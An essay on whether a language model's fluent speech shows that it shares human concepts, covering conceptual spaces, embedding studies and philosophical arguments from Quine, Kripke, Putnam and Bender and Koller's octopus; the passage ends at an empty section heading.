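# Does fluent language from an AI system show that it shares our concepts?

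## What it would mean to share a concept

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The best current models answer questions, explain, argue and joke about as well as a competent speaker does. This ability is called linguistic fluency, whatever goes on inside the system. A concept is a person's or system's capacity to sort things into a kind and reason about that kind. Someone with the concept of a lemon can pick out lemons, expects them to be sour, and can work out what to substitute for one in a recipe. Many people infer, without noticing the inference, that a system has our concept of a lemon because it talks about lemons as we do. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether this inference is sound, partly because they mean different things by "sharing a concept".

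### From speech to concepts

Among people, fluent language is usually good evidence of shared concepts. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, point out that everyday sentences draw on what the speaker knows, wants and how the speaker reasons, so listeners habitually infer a speaker's thoughts from speech. Alan Turing built a test on this habit in 1950, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. The habit is reliable among people because the speaker also has eyes, hands and a childhood roughly like the listener's, and learned the word "lemon" with lemons around. Listeners can leave this shared background unstated because people nearly always have it. With a language model, we have the speech but can't assume the background.

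An article in The Conversation gives an early example of the habit going wrong. GPT-3, a model from 2020, continued a sentence about peanut butter and pineapples with a pleasant remark about sweet and savoury flavours. When asked why peanut butter and feathers taste great together, it replied just as smoothly that both have a nutty flavour. Current models rarely make such obvious mistakes, so their users get fewer warnings of this kind.

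Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two abilities that are easy to confuse in fluent speech. Formal linguistic competence means getting the form of a language right, such as knowing that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, or that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are". Functional linguistic competence means using language to do things in the world, which requires reasoning, general knowledge, social sense and keeping track of a situation. They put knowledge of word meanings on the formal side and general conceptual knowledge on the functional side, so whether an AI system shares our concepts is mostly a question about functional competence. In one of their examples of the gap between the two, models of the time handled the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly but had trouble inferring from it that if the syntax improves, the semantics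 does too.

Brain research supports a distinction between language and thought. A network of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but does not respond reliably when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. People with global aphasia, who have lost almost all language, can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. This is good evidence that thought can survive without language, but it doesn't bear directly on the reverse case, a fluent machine without concepts. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) also objects that separate brain networks in adults do not show that language and thought develop separately in children.

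In the 2024 version of their paper, Mahowald and colleagues judged models' formal competence in English to be near human level and their functional competence to be patchy. Models have improved a great deal since, so that assessment is out of date, but the distinction between formal and functional competence doesn't depend on it. The distinction only requires that producing well-formed language and using it well be different achievements, so that evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

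### How a language model learns

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text, which software first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers repeat this over the whole body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then fine-tune the model on narrower material, often including people's ratings of its answers.

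A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which successive layers revise based on the surrounding tokens. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists, so "lemon" lands near "lime" without anyone programming in facts about fruit. A well-known thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on an undersea cable concerns whether such patterns could ever connect the word to the fruit. Many current models also learn from images, with part of the network turning patches of a picture into lists of numbers that the rest can process alongside text. An argument that assumes a model was trained only on text does not apply to those models as it stands.

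### Four grades of sharing

Words and concepts do not match one to one. The word "bank" can express two concepts, while "fish" and the German "Fisch" presumably express the same one, and infants can sort things into kinds before they have any words. The extension of a word or concept is the set of things it applies to. Its conceptual role is the pattern of inferences and associations that links it to other concepts, as "fish" is linked to gills, water and the need to eat it fresh. Two phrases can have the same extension but different roles. "Triangle with three equal sides" and "triangle with three equal angles" apply to exactly the same flat figures, but a pupil may understand the first phrase without ever having thought about angles.

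So the claim that two systems share a concept could mean at least four things. The word "fish" is enough to tell them apart.

The weakest sense of sharing a concept is *agreement in use*, which means applying the same words to the same cases, over the cases that come up. Two children who have met only cod, trout and goldfish call all of them fish, and call nothing else fish. Only one of them would also call a dolphin a fish, but nobody will notice this difference unless a dolphin comes up.

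Two systems have the *same extension over all possible cases* if they would sort every case alike, including cases neither will ever meet. No finite test can establish this, so a tester can only pick the cases that the two systems are most likely to sort differently. A cook and a zoologist could have the same extension for "fish" if the cook follows the zoologist on every borderline animal, but they would still judge the similarities between fish differently. For the cook, salmon and mackerel are similar because both are oily, and cod is less similar. The zoologist goes by descent, which puts a lungfish closer to a cow than to a salmon.

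A *structural match* holds when two systems arrange the same items in the same pattern of similarities. For example, a warehouse clerk might see only stock numbers and a record of which items restaurants will accept as substitutes for which others. From that record, the clerk could draw a map of the stock numbers that matches the cook's map of fish point for point, and might still not know that the goods are fish.

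The most demanding grade is *same content*, which requires two concepts to be about the same things and to have the same basis. It is debatable whether the clerk's numbers are about fish, since they come from a fish warehouse, but the clerk doesn't sort them on the cook's basis of taste, smell and texture. A fishmonger blind from birth easily meets the first condition, but whether they meet the second depends on how much the concept relies on sight.

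These grades run roughly from weak to strong, but a stronger grade does not always include the weaker ones. A German cook's concepts and an English cook's can match in structure even if the cooks use none of the same words, and two people with the same content will disagree in use whenever one of them makes a mistake. Fluency is direct evidence only for agreement in use, and only over the cases that people have tried. How much that limit matters depends on whether good performance is what understanding consists of or only evidence of it, a choice that Chen, Grimm and colleagues ask researchers to make explicit in *Machine understanding*. Fluency can settle the question for someone who thinks sharing a concept is nothing more than agreement in use, but anyone else also needs some account of what underlies the system's use of words.

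### Conceptual spaces

The Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors gives an exact, geometric account of that kind in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (2004). He starts from quality dimensions, the ways in which things can strike us as alike or different, such as weight, temperature, pitch and brightness. Some dimensions cannot be separated. Nobody can see a hue without also seeing some brightness and saturation, so these three together make up the domain of colour. An object is a point in the space these dimensions form, with one coordinate per dimension, and the closer two points are, the more similar the objects. This matches how people talk when they say that a walnut tastes more like a hazelnut than like popcorn. Not every dimension is a smooth scale. Biological descent, for example, is a branching tree, in which distance is the length of the path between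 two species.

Within a domain the usual measure is weighted Euclidean distance. For two points $x$ and $y$,

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-y_i)^2}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the coordinates on dimension $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight, or importance, of that dimension. In *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) the weights within a domain add up to 1. Similarity then falls off exponentially with distance, for example as $e^{-c\,d}$ for some positive constant $c$.

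An invented example shows how the weights can affect which word a taster uses. On scales from 0 to 10, lemon scores 3 for sweetness and 9 for sourness, orange scores 6 and 5, and honey scores 10 and 2. With weights of 0.5 each, the orange is 3.54 from both the lemon and the honey. For a taster who puts 0.8 of the weight on sweetness, the orange is 3.22 from the lemon and 3.82 from the honey. For a taster who puts 0.8 on sourness, those distances are swapped. If lemon is the model case of "sour" for both tasters and honey the model case of "sweet", the first will call the orange sour and the second will call it sweet, even though both give all three foods the same scores.

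Gärdenfors treats concepts as regions of the space. His central proposal, Criterion P, is that "a natural concept is a convex region of a conceptual space". A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points. If two shades both count as green, so does any shade between them. Languages divide up the colours differently, but Gärdenfors conjectures that they all divide them into convex regions. He contrasts these with "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's artificial predicate for things that are green before some date and blue after it, which does not pick out a convex region of ordinary colour space. For everyday nouns, the account needs several domains. *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes the concept of an apple as having a region each for colour, shape and taste, weights for how much each domain matters, and information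 about how they go together.

Convexity fits well with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others, such as robins as better examples of birds than penguins. If each concept has a prototype, a best example (which need not exist), and every object belongs to the concept with the nearest prototype, then every concept occupies a convex region. This is because the points closer to one prototype than to another all lie on one side of a straight boundary midway between the two. A concept's region is where all the sides nearer its prototype overlap, and the overlap of convex regions is always convex. Mathematicians call this division of the space a Voronoi tessellation. A mind that works this way only has to store a few prototypes and can work out the borders when it needs them.

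Gärdenfors thinks that some dimensions are innate or appear very early, including the sensory dimensions and ordinary space. He borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that a creature for which everything was equally similar could never start learning, so some spacing of qualities has to be there first. Children acquire other dimensions later. Until about the age of five, they confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, though they have been talking about "more juice" for years. Some dimensions depend on culture, such as time as a measured line instead of a circle, and science adds a few, as Newton did when he separated mass from weight. So a speaker can use a word fluently while lacking a dimension that other speakers use to understand it.

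In practice, researchers use behaviour to infer how concepts are structured. *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World* (Scholz, 2025) describes the standard method. Researchers collect people's judgements of how similar pairs of items are, use a program to place the items so that the distances between them fit the judgements, and choose the number of dimensions that fits best. The resulting axes have no labels, so someone has to look at them and decide that one is hue and another brightness. In terms of the four grades, the procedure yields structure, and the person interpreting the axes supplies the content.

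Gärdenfors's framework also gives a reason to expect that people with different concepts can converse smoothly. In *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, Warglien and Gärdenfors (2013) model communication as a mapping between the speakers' conceptual spaces and look for fixpoints, which are meanings that the exchange leaves unchanged. If the concepts are convex, speakers can in general settle on a joint meaning even when they start from different spaces. This weakens any inference from successful conversation to matching concepts.

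### Doubts about convexity

Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, argues that Gärdenfors's reasons for treating concepts as convex regions support only a weaker claim. If an object belongs to a concept, then anything between that object and the prototype should belong too, since it resembles the prototype even more. But this only requires the region to be star-shaped, meaning that a straight line from the prototype to any member stays inside it. A starfish outline is star-shaped but not convex, because a straight line between the tips of neighboring arms passes outside it. Star-shaped regions explain as well as convex ones why robins seem to be better examples of birds than penguins.

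He also shows that nearest-prototype cells are convex only under certain assumptions. If people add up differences dimension by dimension instead of measuring straight-line distance, the borders can bend. They can also bend if distances to different prototypes are weighted differently, perhaps because a person has met many examples of one concept and few of another. For example, if distance to the prototype lime counts twice as much as distance to the prototype lemon, the lime region shrinks to a disc and the lemon region becomes everything around it, which is not convex.

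Gärdenfors has replied that convexity is a testable prediction and was never meant to hold in every application. That seems fair, provided we can identify natural concepts without appealing to convexity; otherwise any counterexample can be dismissed as unnatural. One option is to count a concept as natural if many languages have a basic word for it and children learn it without much teaching. Scholz raises a different objection, that orcs and gods come out as natural kinds on Gärdenfors's account. Convexity reflects how tidily a thinker groups things, and a tidy group need not correspond to anything in the world. The dispute matters less for comparing people with machines, because we can compare the distances in two spaces whether or not the regions are convex.

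### Looking for the geometry inside networks

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested whether trained networks form convex regions. They used models for images, spoken digits, text, wrist movements and pictures of blood cells, and measured convexity in two ways. First, they took two items that the network puts in the same class, picked ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their internal representations, passed those points through the remaining layers, and counted how many the network put in that class too. Second, they linked each item to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path through these links between two members of a class, and counted how many of the items along the path were also members.

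Both scores were well above what random labels would give, in every kind of model, and generally rose when the researchers fine-tuned the network on the categories in question. Some of this convexity comes from the network's design. The last layer's regions are convex whatever the network has learned, and other standard components also favour convexity, so the informative results come from the earlier layers. The researchers also tested whether classes with more convex regions after pretraining were easier to recognise after fine-tuning, as Gärdenfors's view would suggest. They call the association strong, but the correlations were 0.22 and 0.24, so convexity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in how well classes were recognised.

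Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, come closer to addressing whether concepts are shared. They found that convexity in image models correlates with how well the models agree with human judgements of which of three items is the odd one out. But convexity describes the form of a concept, so two systems could both have perfectly convex regions and still draw every border in a different place.

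A more direct approach is to look for human quality dimensions in a language model's embeddings. In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) wanted to read off how sweet a banana is from the model's embedding of "banana". They embedded the description "a very sweet food" and scored each food by how closely its embedding aligned with the description's. They used a description rather than examples of sweet foods because a direction found from "banana" alone could equally represent yellowness. The method hardly worked at first because general descriptions and names of particular foods sit in different parts of the embedding space. So they fine-tuned the model to bring descriptions and examples closer together, using 123 properties with seven examples each, such as the Nile and the Amazon for "long river".

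They then tested the rankings against a dataset that describes 590 foods on six dimensions of taste. For Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, the average score rose from 53.5, barely better than guessing, to 72.4. It reached 77.6 for sweetness but only 64.4 for bitterness. The fine-tuning examples were not focused on perception and contained no rankings, so the model must already have learned most of the information about taste from text. This is a partial structural match with human taste, along dimensions that the researchers chose. When they showed the same model a few examples and asked it directly to compare pairs of foods, it scored 51.2. The model is small by current standards, and a better one would do better. Still, its embeddings held an ordering of tastes that its answers did not show, so a system's use of words can also understate what it has learned.

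## Whether patterns of word use fix what words mean

It is tempting to think that enough fluency would settle whether a system shares our concepts, since a system that used every word as we do, in every sentence, could hardly mean anything else by them. Several philosophers argued against this decades before anyone built a fluent language model. Their argument has two premises:

1. Any pattern of word use fits more than one assignment of meanings to the words.
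2. Apart from use, nothing makes one of those assignments the right one.

Premise 1 alone implies that use does not fix meaning. Together with premise 2, it implies that nothing fixes meaning, for people or for machines. Critics of language models usually accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. They think something besides use fixes what people mean, and that a system trained only on text lacks it.

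### Rabbits, sums and cats

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, and so is a brief stage in a rabbit's life. If "gavagai" meant either of these, people would say it on exactly the same occasions. The linguist could point to the animal's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether they are the same gavagai. A "yes" would rule out rabbit parts only if the linguist has correctly translated the word for "same". If that word really means "belongs to the same animal as", then "yes" is the right answer for rabbit parts too. Any further test relies on other words, and the linguist can always keep "rabbit part" as the translation by changing how those words are translated.

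Salis (2025) notes in *Model-Based Semantics* that Quine held verbal behaviour to be all the evidence an interpreter has. Quine concluded that a linguist translating "gavagai" is not missing some hidden fact about its meaning, and that the same is true of two neighbours who both speak English. In practice, we end such questions about meaning by taking our own language at face value. *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) examines a version of this move in the philosophy of mathematics and finds that it yields only platitudes, such as that "27" refers to 27. A language model can easily produce these platitudes too.

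Quine's linguist can't see into anyone's mind. Saul Kripke removed that handicap in a 1982 book on the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose that someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

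Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions, so if they want to go on as before, perhaps they should answer 5. Kripke admits the suggestion is absurd but asks which fact makes it false. His sceptic allows the person perfect access to everything about their past behaviour and state of mind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reviews the facts that Kripke considers and rejects. One is a general rule in the person's head, but a rule is made of more symbols, which can also have deviant readings. Another is the person's disposition to answer with the sum. But nobody has a disposition to add numbers too long to take in, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers. Appealing to the greater simplicity of addition doesn't help either, because simplicity is a reason to prefer one hypothesis about the facts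 to another, and the sceptic is asking what those facts are. Doubts of this kind can arise about any word. *Explaining away Kripke's Wittgenstein* raises one about the first time a speaker says "I love Sarah", and Goodman's "grue" raises one about "green".

Kripke also considers a machine that embodies addition. A real machine is finite and sometimes breaks down, so its outputs match addition only if somebody has already decided which of them are malfunctions. Researchers can read every number inside a language model, which is the kind of complete access Kripke gives his sceptic. If he is right, those numbers don't determine what the model means by "plus", though they can still show that it doesn't add the way a schoolchild does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many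 small patterns that each cover a narrow range of numbers. A system like that could get every sum anyone has tried right and still diverge from addition on others, as quus does.

Kripke's response, which he finds in Wittgenstein, is to stop looking for a fact that fixes what a speaker means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic concludes that nothing in a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life determines what they mean. We may still say that someone means plus, as long as their answers agree with everyone else's. By that standard, a model that adds correctly also means plus, and sharing a concept consists of agreement in use. But Wright (1984) points out that a community provides no better basis for objective meaning than a lone speaker does, since the sceptic can ask what all of us have meant.

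Hilary Putnam's argument, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), is a piece of mathematics. Take any permutation $p$, a one-to-one reshuffling of all the objects there are. Now reinterpret the whole language. A name that used to refer to $a$ now refers to $p(a)$, and a predicate that used to apply to the things in a set $F$ now applies to the things that $p$ puts in their place. Then

$$a \in F \quad \text{if and only if} \quad p(a) \in p(F)$$

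so "Felix is a cat" is true on the new interpretation exactly when it was true on the old one. If we treat relations in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value. Putnam's own example is an interpretation of "a cat is on a mat" on which "cat" actually refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. He constructs it so that the sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation, as well as in the actual one. So even a complete list of which sentences would be true in which circumstances leaves open what the words refer to.

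Nobody disputes the mathematics, but David Lewis replied in the 1980s by rejecting premise 2. He argued that some properties are more natural than others. Cats resemble one another, while the things an arbitrary permutation puts in their place may have nothing in common. On his view, a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use reasonably well, which favours cats over cherries and plus over quus. Putnam had already answered that any extra condition of this sort is "just more theory", more sentences for a permutation to reinterpret. Lewis said that the condition constrains which interpretations are correct, whether or not anybody states it. He seems right, though he has to assume that some kinds are more natural than others independently of who is describing them. If so, any help naturalness gives in fixing what our words mean also applies to a language model's words.

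### The octopus on the telegraph line

To cast doubt on machines in particular, a critic has to find something that people have and models lack. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, look for this difference in the training data. They define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent that people can use it to convey, and they define understanding as recovering $i$ from $e$. Text contains expressions but no intents, so a learner that sees only text doesn't see any of these pairs.

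They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A accepts the reply because A supplies its meaning. Then a bear attacks, A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to send.

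Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus hasn't learned meaning, and they predict that its language will sooner or later diverge from that of someone who has. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, also takes them to mean that harder questions must expose its shallow understanding. The prediction looked right at the time. When Bender and Koller gave the bear prompt to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears, so this test no longer distinguishes them from people.

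That does not refute the claim about meaning, for two reasons. A system could pass every such test and still lack the link between words and things. Also, the claim is only about systems trained on nothing but form. Bender and Koller allow that a learner could pick up some meaning from photographs, from texts that people have labelled with semantic relations, and conceivably from the test cases programmers include with their code. Most leading models have had training of this kind.

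Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object to the definition of meaning itself. Many words and phrases have meaning without referring to anything, such as "perpetual motion machine" or "aphid-sized accordion". Even when a word has referents, they may not determine its meaning. We can imagine postage stamps made of glass, stamps that exist only online, or stamps that ants make out of scent. A person who knows the word hasn't considered all of these, so they can't have learned it as a list of stamps. They learned roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver it. On this view, called conceptual role semantics, a word's meaning consists mostly of its links to other concepts, such as payment, letter and delivery. These links would explain why, when credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew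 at once that they could buy stamps with them.

If that is right, we can't infer what a system means from the kind of data it was trained on. We have to look at how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill also respond to the worry that text holds too little information. Human conceptual roles generated the text, so a learner may be able to work back from text to roles, as astronomers worked back from the motion of the moon to gravity. They mention a result from the study of dynamical systems, that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a single measurement repeated over time. The result holds only under conditions that text may well not meet, but it does show that our intuitions about what a learner can't get from a stream of words are not very reliable.

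The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus couldn't find a coconut, but they count reference as one optional part of a conceptual role. For them the octopus lacks part of the meaning, while for Bender and Koller it lacks all of it. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, traces the disagreement to two traditions, one that takes the basic use of symbols to be communication and one that takes it to be calculation. Someone who invents a notation to solve a problem means something by its symbols even if nobody else ever sees them. The calculation view makes the question about machines easier to investigate, but it needs a standard for how much overlap counts as sharing a meaning. If meaning is conceptual role, people share meanings only to a degree, because no two people connect "stamp" to exactly the same things.

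*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) considers a similar approach, in which phrases refer to the world as speakers conceive of it, and finds that it suits language models better than theories that tie words directly to things. The paper adds that such accounts normally assume the speaker is conscious of a representation, so a model's words would have to be grounded in some other way.

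A bolder reply grants that meaning requires reference but denies that text lacks it. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential semantics, the links among words, from referential semantics, the links between words and things. In an earlier answer to the octopus, he argued that a system can probably learn both from text alone, because people talk about the world they live in and the pattern of their words roughly matches the structure of that world. He imagines a radio that receives only talk programmes and has a camera with a single pixel. It learns from the talk that "violet" is used much like "purple" and less like "yellow", and it gets an arrangement of colours from the camera. If the words and the colours are arranged in the same way, the radio can align the two arrangements and work out which word goes with which colour.

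He tested part of this on a language model trained on books and Wikipedia and a separate model trained on photographs. He used a few matched words and images to compute a linear map from one model's embeddings to the other's, then tested the map on images he had held back. For 68 per cent of these images, the right word was among the nearest hundred out of 79,059, and larger language models did better. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) uses similar findings in the same way, against an octopus example it calls the Statistician Octopus.

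The results are far better than chance, but they are only limited evidence against the octopus argument. A mapping that lands in the right hundred words may have found only the right general topic. More importantly, the process started from matched pairs, which the octopus doesn't have. A full answer to Bender and Koller would require deriving the map from the shapes alone, which is the task of unsupervised alignment. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) reject the whole approach in *Why machines do not understand*, arguing that symbols stored on a hard drive are inert and are not language as people use it. That is a fair description of stored symbols, but it doesn't rule out a learner recovering something about how people use language from them.

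### Three points and their labels

The radio's trick works only if the colours are not all equally far apart. To see why, suppose we know the distances between three words, A, B and C, in a model, and between three fruits on a scale of sourness, and we want to work out which word goes with which fruit.

If all the distances are equal, all six ways of matching A, B and C to the fruits fit, and there is no reason to prefer any of them. But if the distances are uneven, there may be only one match. Say A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 2 apart, and A and C are 3 apart, while lime and lemon are 1 apart, lemon and orange are 2 apart, and lime and orange are 3 apart. B is in both the closest pair of words and the middle pair, and lemon is in both the closest pair of fruits and the middle pair. So B is "lemon", A is "lime" and C is "orange", and no other labelling fits. We can work this out from the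 distances without anybody pointing at a fruit.

Some real domains are so symmetrical that distances alone can't settle which label goes with which point. The four compass points form a square, and there are eight ways to turn or flip a square onto itself, so distances leave eight possible labellings. Someone who learns which way is north still can't tell east from west. Once they also learn east, they can work out the rest, as Pavlick says of a person lost in the woods. She and a colleague tried a version of this on GPT-3, using a small grid world written out as text. Van Duijn and colleagues report that the model could generalize from a few examples to direction words it had not been shown, even after the two researchers rotated the whole world. It could not do so when they scrambled which word went with which direction, so it had been relying on the structure. Pavlick notes that the largest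 models did much better than chance at tasks like this but were still far from perfect.

Even a structure that allows only one labelling leaves a problem, which the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. He was criticising Bertrand Russell's claim that all we know of the physical world is its structure. If three villages lie on a straight road, the second 1 kilometre past the first and the third 2 kilometres past the second, the distances between them are again 1, 2 and 3. A, B and C therefore fit the villages exactly as well as they fit the fruits. We can use the distances to work out which word names which fruit only if we already know that the words are about fruit.

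Newman's own version was harsher. For any three things, such as a shoe, a Tuesday and Denmark, we can define a "distance" between each pair so that the values are 1, 2 and 3. So if we know only that three things stand in *some* relation with this structure, we know little more than that there are three things. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On one, we know only how many things there are. On the other, we know the structure of their relations, which is a great deal, but not which things stand in them.

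Only the milder point applies to comparisons between people and machines. Isaac considers the worry that matching structures share only their number of members misguided, and attributes it to applying a narrow notion from logic in richer settings. Researchers comparing two conceptual spaces decide what the distances measure before they look for a match, for example how similar people judge two fruits to be. That rules out the shoe, the Tuesday and Denmark, as would Lewis, since the distance between them is an extremely unnatural relation. But it doesn't rule out the villages, because length along a road is at least as natural as sourness. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, defends Russell by arguing that knowledge of structure is informative and may be the most we can hope for. Applied to shared concepts, that limit would mean we could establish a structural match but not the next grade,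 sameness of content.

### Two worlds with one vocabulary

Nissani's *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) in effect applies the problem of the villages to a whole language. Nissani models a language as a one-to-one map $L$ from a set of concepts $K$ to a set of words $W$, and the probability of each word in each context. People learn all of these together. A language model receives the words and learns the probabilities, but it never learns $K$ or $L$.

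We can imagine a second community in a world so different that its set of concepts, $K'$, has no member in common with ours, $K$. It could happen to have the same number of concepts, and so the same number of words, and those words could follow one another with the same probabilities as ours. Since the sound of a word is arbitrary, the words could sound the same too. A model trained on our texts would then have learned their language just as well as ours, and nothing it had learned would determine whether a word expresses a concept in $K$ or in $K'$. Nissani infers that the model's words have no connection to concepts at all.

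He concedes that the coincidence may be extremely improbable but says it only needs to be possible. We can roughly estimate how improbable it is by comparing only the order of the distances between items, from shortest to longest. Three items have three distances, and relabelling the items can produce any order, so three items always match any other three under some labelling. Four items have six distances, which have 720 possible orders, but the items can be labelled in only 24 ways. If every order were equally likely, an unrelated set of four would match under some labelling one time in 30. For five items the figure is one in 30,240, and for ten it is about one in $3 \times 10^{49}$. A language has tens of thousands of words. Real domains are not random. Hues and the hours on a clock both form circles, for example, so small parts of a language could easily match by accident, but a match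 across the whole language would be much less likely.

Improbability is a very good reply if the question is whether a learner could work out from text what the text is about, because nobody expects a learner, human or otherwise, to rule out every bare possibility. But Nissani might instead be asking, as Kripke's sceptic does, what *makes* the model's words about our world. Probability is irrelevant to that question. An obvious candidate answer is that the model learned from texts that we wrote and the other community didn't. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) is about whether a model's words can refer through this kind of link to a community of speakers.

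The idea that the two sets of concepts have nothing in common has a further problem. Piantadosi and Hill note that a symbol means "and" only if it combines with "true" and "false" in the right way. Combining in that way may also be enough. If the second community has a word that behaves exactly like our "and" in every context, it is hard to see what could stop it from expressing the concept *and*. The same goes for "not", "if" and "seven". Two communities whose words behave identically would therefore have to share at least their logic and arithmetic, so Nissani can't consistently claim that the statistics are identical and the concepts wholly separate.

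Donald Davidson made a more general argument of this kind in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). To interpret a stranger's speech, we have to assume that most of the stranger's beliefs are true by our own standards (the principle of charity). Otherwise we couldn't connect any sentence with the circumstances in which they say it. We can then find particular points where the stranger's concepts differ from ours, but only against a large background of agreement. We therefore couldn't interpret a wholly alien scheme of concepts, and Davidson thought that if we couldn't interpret any of the stranger's speech, we'd have no grounds for calling it a language. By this argument, either we can translate some of what the second community says, and their concepts overlap with ours, or we can translate none of it, and we have no reason to think they are talking.

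Many philosophers find this too hasty. Thomas Nagel replied that people who never developed beyond the mental age of nine couldn't make sense of our physics and would be wrong to conclude that we had no such concepts. Wittgenstein's best-known remark on the subject also suggests otherwise: "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Just before it, he says that a visitor to a country with entirely strange traditions can master the language and still not understand the people. On the usual reading, words get their point from how their speakers live, and a lion's life is too unlike ours. Davidson would question whether we have grounds for saying that the lion is talking. The two views are easier to reconcile if Wittgenstein meant that we could translate the lion's sentences and still not understand why anyone would say them.

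Language models fit neither picture very well. A lion eats, sleeps and gets hurt, so its existence is more like ours than a language model's is, yet we have no trouble understanding language models. One explanation is that the human writing they are trained on reflects much of human life. Another is that readers supply the meaning themselves, as A did for the octopus. Nissani suspects the second, and adds that an intelligent ant from the other community would read the same output just as easily and take it to be about ant matters. This is also a reason for caution about Davidson's principle, because an interpreter who starts by assuming agreement will find plenty of it, which makes the finding weak evidence that the agreement was already there.

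### Whether people are any better off

Quine, Kripke and Putnam weren't writing about machines in particular, and their arguments apply equally to people. If they show that a language model means nothing by "rabbit", they show the same about the reader. The arguments about the octopus and the second community are different because both rely on a contrast with people, so it matters exactly what that contrast is.

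Those who think patterns of word use don't fix meaning usually say that contact with things through the senses is also needed. Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, says that ChatGPT lacks "direct sensorimotor grounding", the ability to connect a word such as "cat" to cats by seeing and handling them. He doesn't require this for words like "if", which have uses but no referents. Bender and Koller cite evidence that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and that toddlers of about a year and a half learned a new word when the speaker was attending to the same object as they were, but not when the speaker was behind a screen. These findings are about how children learn words, and they leave open whether a very different learner, with vastly more text, could do it another way.

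Contact with things settles which part of the world a word is about, so a person who has tasted limes won't use "lime" to mean a village. It doesn't solve Quine's problem, because anyone who sees a rabbit also sees rabbit parts and a stage in a rabbit's life. Nor does it distinguish plus from quus. People probably agree on those cases because they generalise from examples in similar ways. A machine could have contact with things without generalising as we do, or the reverse. A robot with excellent cameras might sort what it sees in ways that no human would choose, while a model without any senses might have learned our ways of sorting from our prose.

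Speakers' intentions are another candidate for what fixes meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that, for Putnam, speakers can rely on their community for the reference of a word like "water" only if they intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as everyone else. Whether language models can have such intentions is controversial. Even if they can't, appealing to intention doesn't answer the sceptic, because Kripke's question about "plus" applies equally to the intention to mean the same stuff. We would need to know what makes it an intention about sameness rather than "quameness".

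For some words, machines already have the kind of contact with the world that critics ask for. Van Duijn and colleagues point to agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer and see the results. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it has had feedback from the world about "file" and "delete", which the octopus never got about "coconut". But the feedback mostly arrives as more text, and it changes the model's parameters only if developers later train the model on it. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no experiment that tests whether acting this way changes how a model represents the words.

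## Sharing a concept through a language community

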